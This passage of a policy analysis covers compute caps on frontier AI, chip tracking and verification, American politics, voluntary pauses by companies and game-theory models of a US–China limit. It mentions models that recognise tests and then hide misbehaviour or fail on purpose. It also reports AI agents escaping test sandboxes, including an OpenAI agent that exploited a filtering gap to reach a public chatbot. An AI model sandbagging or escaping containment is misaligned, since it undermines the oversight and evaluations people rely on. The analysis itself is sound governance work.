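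Test results also depend on how long a model may think. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complains in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that standard comparisons ignore this. In Kaplan's figures, Anthropic ran Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public ones, which may understate GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer facing a limit would want its own model to score low, and could submit it with a short thinking time. A law would have to fix the time allowed, or let evaluators inside the company use the same settings as its staff.

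Evaluators can't easily correct for a model that recognises a test. Such a model may hide misbehaviour, as Anthropic worries about Fable 5.2, or deliberately fail at tasks it could do, and its score would then be too low when the danger was greatest. An index score is also available only after training, when someone could already steal the model or secretly use it. The score can therefore trigger a block on release or internal use, but it can't prevent a dangerous training run.

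A law could instead respond to how fast the scores are rising. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms 38% of the time when the pace had not changed. The result can also depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

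A faster rise in scores also doesn't show what caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both jumps, if Anthropic adopted it later. METR had internal data and staff interviews to support its view that AI assistance was the main cause at Anthropic, but a regulator with only the scores could not tell which explanation was right.

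### Estimates of risk

A limit on risk would target what people fear, but risk is the hardest quantity to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one part of a risk estimate, in which evaluators ask novices to carry out steps that stand in for a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. If four of 20 succeed alone and eight of 20 succeed with the model, the success rate has doubled, but chance could easily produce that gap in such small groups. Assessors must then guess how many people would attempt an attack, whether other defences would stop them, and how many victims would die.

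Experience can't correct such estimates quickly. Suppose assessors put a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1% a month when it is really 3%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 89% if they were right and 69% if they were wrong, so they would learn very little from such a year. Estimates of risk also depend on capability evaluations. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that these evaluations were not on track for their intended role in policy.

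### What it would cost to repair the measures

The obvious remedy for drift is to lower the threshold every year. To offset sixfold annual gains, the 10^24 ceiling would have to fall to about 5 × 10^21 within three years, half the level at which the draft agreement now starts requiring monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, could finish a run that size in about a week. The rule would cover more and more small laboratories and eventually, Scher and colleagues fear, ordinary home computers.

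Nobody knows in advance how fast the cap should fall, either. If lawmakers assumed that efficiency improved sixfold a year and it actually improved threefold, the cap would be eight times too strict after three years. If it improved 20-fold, the cap would be 37 times too loose. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

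Using several measures together would catch models that a single measure misses. A rule that stopped any model with an OpenAI loss below 0.89 or a score above 145 would have stopped o3 because of its score. It would also have stopped GPT-4.5, which was less capable than o3 or even o1. Kaplan proposes tracking loss, a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to the share of model-building work that AI does and to whether monitoring is improving.

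A law that uses several measures will produce more false alarms or miss more dangerous models, depending on how it combines them. If four independent measures each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, a rule that acts on any single flag will stop 34% of them. If each catches 80% of dangerous models, a rule that acts only when all four agree will catch only 41%. Real measures overlap, so both errors would be less common than these figures suggest, but lawmakers would still have to choose which error they preferred, and those who expect a catastrophe to be final should accept the false alarms.

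Limits on research would address the cause of the drift. Scher and colleagues propose such limits, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Under their proposal, any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run before it started. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research.

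Such a rule would be difficult because it would have to cover so much work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better training recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. The combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. That is much slower than Ho and colleagues estimate for the frontier. If data matters as much in large models, a ban on new algorithms would miss most of the gain. The draft agreement also covers methods of selecting and generating data, but this comes close to regulating the ordinary business of search engines, publishers and others who collect and clean text.

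## Engineering studies: finding chips and checking how they are used

### Counting the chips

Every cap on compute depends on knowing how many AI chips exist and where they are, and the easiest place to count them is the factory. TSMC, which makes almost all advanced AI chips, also does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of both this packaging and this memory in 2025. Inspectors could therefore check one firm's figures against another's. For example, if the memory makers shipped enough for a million chips and TSMC reported packaging 900,000, the firms would have to explain the difference.

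Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's records of about 20 million H100-equivalents, which run to about the end of 2025. The records identify the owner of 15.7 million. Chinese companies as a group hold another 1.1 million, and a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners holds the remaining 3.4 million. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in. Epoch AI's search for large data centres, which used permits, company documents and satellite images, had located only about 15% of the total.

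The stock has probably reached around 50 million since then, if total compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Concentrated ownership makes inspection easier. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so audits of these five American companies would cover most of it. But the data leaves out smuggled chips and does not show who uses the chips or where.

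Outsiders' estimates are also too rough to enforce a treaty, which would need the companies' own sales records. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s and similar H200s in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% range from 356,000 to 501,000. That range spans 145,000 chips, more than the largest AI data centre held in August 2024.

### Registering new chips and checking where they are

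A registry would give each new chip a unique identity and record every move from the factory until the chip was destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, expects a registry to need engineering work but no new science. The registry would reveal how much compute each company and government had, which many of them consider secret. An oppressive government could also use it to decide whose chips to take.

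A registry records where a chip should be, so inspectors would still need to check where it actually is. A server in a known place could send the chip a request that only that chip could answer correctly, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Inspectors could often work out which country the chip is in by combining timings from several servers. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

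The H100 already has security hardware that could sign such replies. The method reveals only a rough location, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that new chips will need stronger protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

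### Looking for hidden sites

Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or big chillers normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

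The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is the best test of satellite detection so far, but the sample was small and the sites may not have been trying to hide. Such a program could also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would give inspectors a thousand false leads.

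Electricity records could narrow the list, because data centres draw steady power day and night while most businesses don't. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw steady power. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead inspectors to the wrong site. Inspectors would also need the local utility's help, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records.

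Sales records, building permits and bank transfers could reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside, but collecting them would also reveal confidential information about many innocent companies. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to work well, because employees know what a project is for, which satellite images can't show. However, smaller sites have fewer employees and leave fewer records.

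Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders might not find a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government hid it, though sites near the top of that range would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than searching for buildings.

### Inspectors, cameras and cables

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology. The main cost is staff, and the main objection is that foreign inspectors would have access to commercial and military sites. Inspectors also can't tell from a count what the chips are computing.

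Limiting the links between chips would restrict their use without anyone having to read a developer's code. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering customers mostly requires sending text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything else. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari agrees that limits imposed from outside the chip could be ready soon, but calls limits built into the chip speculative.

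The speed of the slow link is easy to get wrong. Suppose several groups of chips train a model with 100 billion weights together and exchange a 200-gigabyte update each time. One proposal, from a consultation by the American export control agency, would let a chip exchange data outside its group at just under one gigabyte a second. Even if a whole group shared that allowance, each exchange would take about three and a half minutes. That would hardly slow a project that exchanged updates every 38 minutes, as at least one has done. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than two days, yet the link could still carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second.

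A group could also train a model by itself. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 128 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months but need almost 50 years to reach 10^26. The method could therefore enforce a ceiling near today's frontier, but not the one in the draft international agreement.

Slow links could also help enforce the AI Futures Project's rule that at least 70% of compute must serve outside customers, since inspectors could check that 70% of the chips sat behind them. But a developer could still use those chips to generate practice problems for its next model, because the problems are text, which a slow link can carry easily.

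### Recognising forbidden work

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Regulators could use these records today, though the records don't cover companies that own their chips. Checking customers' identities would help, but a customer could still divide a project among several cloud companies. Nobody would then see the whole project unless the companies shared their records, which would expose customers' business to more people.

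Researchers have trained programs to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data from an MIT computing centre. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs were forbidden and a program classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 forbidden jobs and wrongly flag 495 permitted ones, so about five in six flags would be false. Inspectors would also face a harder task than the test, because nearly every job in an AI data centre is AI and they would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training. Nobody has systematically tested these programs on people trying to fool them.

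### Chips that report their own use

A chip could count its own operations, which would solve much of this problem. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to alter the counts. One proposed design would spread about 10,000 security circuits across the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor between the chip and the outside world and seals both in a case that erases the processor's secrets if anyone opens it.

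Either design could also switch a chip off. In one version, a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal speed. The idea has a precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But few governments would accept chips that another country could disable. Some designers suggest requiring several governments to approve each licence.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to matter. If chip companies began in January 2027, the meters would reach that point between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project expects AI to fully automate software engineering before then. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and then add it to existing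 chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed this design among those with no working prototype.

Ansari argues that protection against tampering may be enough if it ensures that tampering leaves marks inspectors can find later, because even a government with a specialised laboratory couldn't secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run, so each side would want to inspect the other's designs.

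### Proving what a training run did

A developer could also prove what it had computed by letting inspectors repeat some of the work. During training, it would regularly save the model's weights and a record of the data used since the last save. It would immediately give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each save, so that it couldn't change the record later. Inspectors would then repeat the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive saves.

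This need not take much computation. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 random ones would expose at least one falsified interval with a probability of about 95%. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that is 0.6% of the original computation. Finding somewhere to repeat them is difficult because the weights and data are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties trust, which they call "a tall order". Mathematical proofs could in principle verify the training without revealing anything about the model, but they are too slow for training at this scale.

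Repeating declared work also can't reveal undeclared work, so inspectors would need to account for each chip's time. For example, if verified jobs use 95% of a month's chip-hours at a site with 10,000 H100s, the other 5% is enough for about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An undeclared run could then pass the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in two months.

Confidential computing offers another kind of proof, in which a protected part of the chip runs only approved code and signs a statement of what it ran. Nvidia already sells this feature to protect cloud customers' data, but Ansari writes that it can't yet cover jobs spread across many chips, which include all frontier training. Researchers have also repeatedly bypassed similar protections in ordinary processors. Confidential computing may be useful sooner for testing finished models, where it could show that the model an agency tested was the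 one the company was using. Amodei's capability thresholds would require that assurance.

### What works now and what needs years

The table combines Ansari's ratings with those of Scher and Thiergart and of Koopmanschap and Barten. "Soon" means the method needs engineering work but no basic research. For most methods, none of these studies gives a cost in dollars.

| Method | What it would reveal | Ready? | Main cost | Privacy problem |
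|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are present, and whether any leave | Now | Staff | Outsiders enter secret sites |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Now | Following up false leads | Small |
| Power records | Large, steady users of electricity | Now, as a rough guide | Low, since meters exist | Exposes other businesses |
| Whistleblowers | What a project is for | Now | Rewards and protection | Trade secrets; danger to informants |
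| Cloud records | Who rents chips, and for how long | Now | Low, since providers keep them | Exposes customers' activity |
| Programs that recognise training | The likely type of job | Now with cooperation; unproven against cheats | Investigating false alarms | Exposes customers' activity |
| Chip registry | Owner and official location | Soon | Record-keeping at each sale | Reveals a country's total compute |
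| Timed location checks | Rough location | Soon | Under $1 million for the servers | Small |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Nothing, but prevents large joint runs | Soon, from outside the chip | Less flexible data centres | Small |
| Secure on-chip meters | Operations performed | Five and a half to eight years until common | Under 1% of chip area in one design | Owner's activity; foreign control if they include a switch |
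| Repeating parts of a run | Whether the declared run is genuine | Needs years of research | A data centre that all sides trust | Weights and data could leak |
| Confidential computing for whole clusters | Which code ran | Needs further development | New chips | Small if the protection holds |

Current methods can mostly count chips and find large sites. Methods that could reveal what a chip has computed without exposing its owner's secrets are years away. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can make up for missing technology, since an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a special chip. For the next few years, a limit on research would therefore require companies and governments to reveal much more than a limit on the number of chips would.

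### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three problems: stopping anyone from acquiring new unmonitored chips, finding existing unmonitored chips, and making sure monitored chips aren't used to break the rules. For each method, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which it stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, at thresholds below about 10,000 H100s.

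A ceiling on training compute can be expressed in chip-days. If each H100 again does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it does 4.3 × 10^19 a day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP then takes about 23,000 chip-days, and one of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.3 million.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
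| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6 hours | 23 days | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | 8 months | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 6 years | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 months | 63 years | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The last column comes from a 2023 estimate that covers data centres of every kind and probably missed some in China. Posting two inspectors at a site around the clock takes about ten employees. Staffing 1,325 sites would therefore take about 13,000 people, and staffing 30,000 would take 300,000. Occasional surprise visits would need far fewer people, but inspectors would first have to know that a site existed. In the United States alone, millions of businesses could use 100 kilowatts without attracting attention.

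Training runs longer than about nine months make little commercial sense, so a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach roughly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in one worthwhile run. Breaking a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would require hiding about 86,000 chips, which satellites would have a good chance of finding, but breaking one of 10^24 would require only 86. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that set a ceiling: two at 10^27, one at 10^25, and the draft by Scher and colleagues at 10^24. The strictest agreement would therefore have to track almost every chip rather than depend on finding buildings.

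The gap will widen if nothing else changes, because better training methods mean that a compute ceiling must be lowered to keep covering the same capability, while better chips fit more compute into a building that analysts can't recognise in satellite images. If a new chip did twice as much work per watt as the H100, a site using just under 10 megawatts could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months.

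The other two problems don't get harder so quickly. Officials can track chips from TSMC's factory whether the ceiling is high or low, and could stop production if tracking failed. Inspectors who doubted what a monitored site was doing could turn off its power, but only if the host government let them, and the North Korean case showed how little inspectors can achieve when a government refuses. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately assess only technical feasibility and leave out the response to a violation.

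### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Normally, chips share their results after every step, which requires very fast links. In low-communication training, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the sites combined their changes once every 38 minutes.

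These models are far from the frontier. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6% of the draft agreement's ceiling. Ansari cites researchers who are unsure whether the method can keep up with larger runs. But in principle, a hundred sites with 100 chips each could match the 10,000-chip site in the table without any of them looking unusual. If splitting the work between sites wasted 30% of the compute, they would need 11 months instead of eight to reach 10^26 FLOP.

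Dividing a project among more sites also creates more ways for it to leak. If each site had an independent 5% chance of exposure during the project, the chance that at least one of 100 sites would be exposed is over 99%. That helps inspectors only if the first discovery leads them to the rest. Distributed training therefore seriously weakens detection by satellite and power records, weakens whistleblower programmes less, and hardly affects a registry that already records where every chip is. Scher and Thiergart cite distributed training as one reason to track chips rather than data centres, and warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

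### Chips already sold

A complete registry of new chips would still leave out the tens of millions already in use. Their owners would have to declare them when an agreement began, and the declarations would have to be almost complete. If there are 50 million H100-equivalents, an inventory that was 99.9% complete would miss 50,000, five times the number needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in eight months. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million of the 20 million in their data may be impossible to trace from public sources. If one government secretly held a tenth of that million and could use them together, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

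Inspectors could narrow this gap by comparing manufacturers' sales records with owners' declarations, then asking owners to explain any missing chips. Some explanations would be honest, since chips break and firms resell them, and inspectors would have to decide how many to believe.

If governments didn't cap production and the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, chips made after a new security rule took effect would provide 85% of that compute within two years. If a cap held total compute constant and owners replaced a tenth of their chips each year, the new chips would provide only 27% after three years. A strict cap would therefore prolong the period in which most chips lacked secure meters, unless governments also paid owners to exchange old chips for new ones.

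## Surveys, models and diplomacy: whether governments would adopt a limit and keep it

Neither the United States nor China has yet capped how much AI its own companies may train. Most of the evidence on whether they might is American, because American voters, courts and companies leave a fuller public record.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Seven months earlier, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure. Opinion may have changed over a summer of AI accidents even though the 63% and 64% are close,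 because AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone, while Pew's 63% is a share of a total that includes the unsure. Without them, 75% of Pew's respondents said "too quickly".

In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for a ban depends on how the question describes it. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept it after enough testing.

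Support weakens when a question mentions falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when registered voters had to choose in April, a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. The firm works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients. "Stricter rules" also sounds milder than "slowing down", which may explain much of the difference between the two polls.

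Many voters also don't know which country leads in AI. In June, 36% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that China had the more advanced AI, and only 12% named the United States, although American models lead by several months and American companies have far more compute. A president who wanted a limit could argue that this lead leaves time to slow down. 43% of adults consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten consider it that important for the government to keep AI under human control.

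These answers suggest that a moderate limit would be popular, and that a halt by the United States alone would divide the country. They show little about how long support would last once people felt a limit's drawbacks, because none of the questions mentioned a fall in share prices, a delayed medicine or a higher bill for using AI.

### What Washington could do without Congress

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could today require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. It accepts that some of its options, such as an agency with the power to compel audits, may need Congress to act. Under existing statutes, a president could probably start a slowdown more easily than defend it in court.

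The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. A president could use it to direct compute to cybersecurity or safety work, which would leave less for training. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, that defence depends on it and that defence needs can't otherwise be met. Congress wrote the act to increase production, and presidents have used it for that, as with ventilators in 2020, so an order to leave chips idle would require a much broader reading of the act.

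Courts have blocked similar moves. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. In 2022 it held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and a halt to AI training would surely be one. A company could therefore sue with a good chance of winning, though a pause of a few weeks might end before the courts reached a final decision.

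Other powers are narrower. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports but not domestic training. The government can refuse to buy from a company that won't slow down, but that matters only to companies that want its business. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, which is a much milder demand than a limit. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. Congress would have to act to create a licensing agency, make unlicensed training a crime or set a cap that the next president couldn't withdraw.

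States can act in the meantime, because no federal statute overrides their AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's frontier AI laws remain in force. Lotz says the debate over pre-emption continues as power in Washington is about to shift. The three-year ban drafted in 2026 would cover state laws aimed at model development, so it might block a state limit on training but not New York's data centre pause.

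### Companies that paused by themselves

OpenAI has stopped frontier training twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the level of cyberattack ability that the company's safety rules class as "critical". Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

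In its limited August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, then resumed some of it while keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the inference compute it monitored. Altman expected the pause to delay some later releases but not the next one. Investors were already disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. A company that slows down under that pressure is probably giving up something it values. Some commentators, however, suspected that a safety pause could become an excuse for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders have no way to tell which it is.

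On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a closed test environment exploited a gap in how internet address lookups were filtered and contacted a public chatbot. Five days later the company stopped training and testing its newest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quoted its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that it resumed on 23 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access. ChatGPT and the company's paid services kept running during the four-week pause, so the direct effect was on research. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

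OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Customers waited a few weeks for a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November.

Anthropic's pretraining delay runs from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted it. This makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, each of which followed an accident. In the comments, RogerDearnaley argued that Anthropic is giving up more than the delay suggests, because it is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

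It is hard to judge whether either company was following the other. Around the time of OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and stopped non-essential training. But 北京商报 presents these steps as a response to Anthropic's own accidents, in which its models escaped from outside testers' environments. Neither that article nor KQED's mentions a matching pause by Google, Meta or a Chinese developer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after OpenAI resumed. So far, the evidence suggests that leading companies will pause for weeks when they are frightened or want to repair something, and that the competitors behind them will continue.

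### A game with two players

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone as a prisoner's dilemma. Governments face the same dilemma, and a small example shows when they can solve it.

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to limit AI research or to race. If they make the same choice, neither gets ahead and each gains 60 points. A country that races alone gains 80, and the other gains 30. Each country that races also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both. Let *d* be the number of points each country can expect to lose for every country that races. If *d* is 10, the results are as follows, with the American score first.

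| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US limits** | 60, 60 | 20, 70 |
| **US races** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If China limits, the United States gets 70 by racing and 60 by limiting. If China races, it gets 40 by racing and 20 by limiting. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 40 each, although each would get 60 if both limited.

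Racing gains a country 20 − *d* if the other country limits and 30 − *d* if the other races, so a large enough shared danger changes the choice.

| Expected loss from each racer | Best choice if the other limits | Best choice if the other races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Race | Race | Both race |
| 25 | Limit | Race | Both limit or both race, depending on trust |
| 40 | Limit | Limit | Both limit |

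If each country would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, the three rows correspond to each country that races adding 1, 2.5 or 4 percentage points to the risk. Moderate changes in the estimated danger can therefore turn a hopeless negotiation into an easy one. In the middle row, diplomacy alone might be enough, because each side wants to adopt a limit as long as it expects the other to do so.

But each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If the United States thought *d* was 25 and China thought it was 10, China would race whatever the United States did, so the United States would race too. A limit therefore requires both governments to be worried, which gives supporters of limits a reason to share evidence of accidents with the other side.

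Verification can help even when the danger is small. In the first table, a country that secretly races after both have agreed to limit gets 70 if nobody notices, but only 40 if the other side finds out in time to race as well. If the probability of detection is *v*, cheating is worth 70 − 30*v* on average. That is less than the 60 from keeping the agreement once *v* is above one third, so inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect.

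They do have to be quick. If a cheater could secure 65 points before anyone noticed, even certain detection would not deter it. If false alarms ended the agreement 10% of the time, keeping to the limit would be worth only 58 points, and *v* would have to be above 40%.

Real governments can also adjust their choices as they go. The AI Futures Project suggests that trusted risk assessments would let companies slow down in small steps, each waiting for the others to match it before slowing further. A company whose rivals broke the arrangement would then fall behind by one step instead of losing the whole race. The group calls this arrangement very fragile, since any single company could restart the race. It becomes more fragile with more companies, and several American and several Chinese developers are competing.

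### How much time a limit would gain

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up because it would have nothing new from America to copy. Closing a six-month gap in twelve months would mean that Chinese progress ran at half its present speed. A deal that bound both countries could gain years and potentially decades.

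Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up in about six months if America paused. These estimates are uncertain mainly because Chinese companies might distill or steal American models. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined government, so racing might only give China the same model a little later. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing research while improving security could even lengthen the American lead.

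The group has also modelled milder measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, by group member Lifland (2026), estimates how far each would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
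| Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers and their AI assistants keep working during those six weeks, and in the model their work matters more than the start date of one run. A waiting period applies to each new generation of AI models, so its effects accumulate.

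These figures are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only significant ones. The model also assumes that AI will strongly speed up its own development, and a waiting period would gain less time if that speedup were weaker.

The group's forecasting has serious critics. In 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the model behind its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, assumed a growth curve that led to runaway progress within a few years almost regardless of the starting values. The group has since replaced that model, but the new one still relies on members' judgments about quantities nobody has measured, so it is more useful for comparing policy measures than for predicting dates.

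Lifland and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from similar facts. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks safety would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try hard to reach a deal. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, so a better estimate of the American lead wouldn't settle the matter.

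### What happens when a limit ends

Opponents of pauses worry about overhang, the stock of unused chips and ideas that could cause AI capabilities to jump when a limit ends. The AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder" and considers it a bigger problem for an international deal, which might last for years, than for an American slowdown, which couldn't last long.

The size of the jump depends on what the limit does not restrict. Ho and colleagues' capability equation gives a rough estimate. Normal progress is about 0.55 units a year. Two years of better methods add 0.59 units, or 13 months of normal progress. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, two years of new chips add 0.168 × log(2.6²), or 0.32 units, which is another seven months.

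| What keeps improving during a two-year freeze on training | Jump afterwards, in months of normal progress | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
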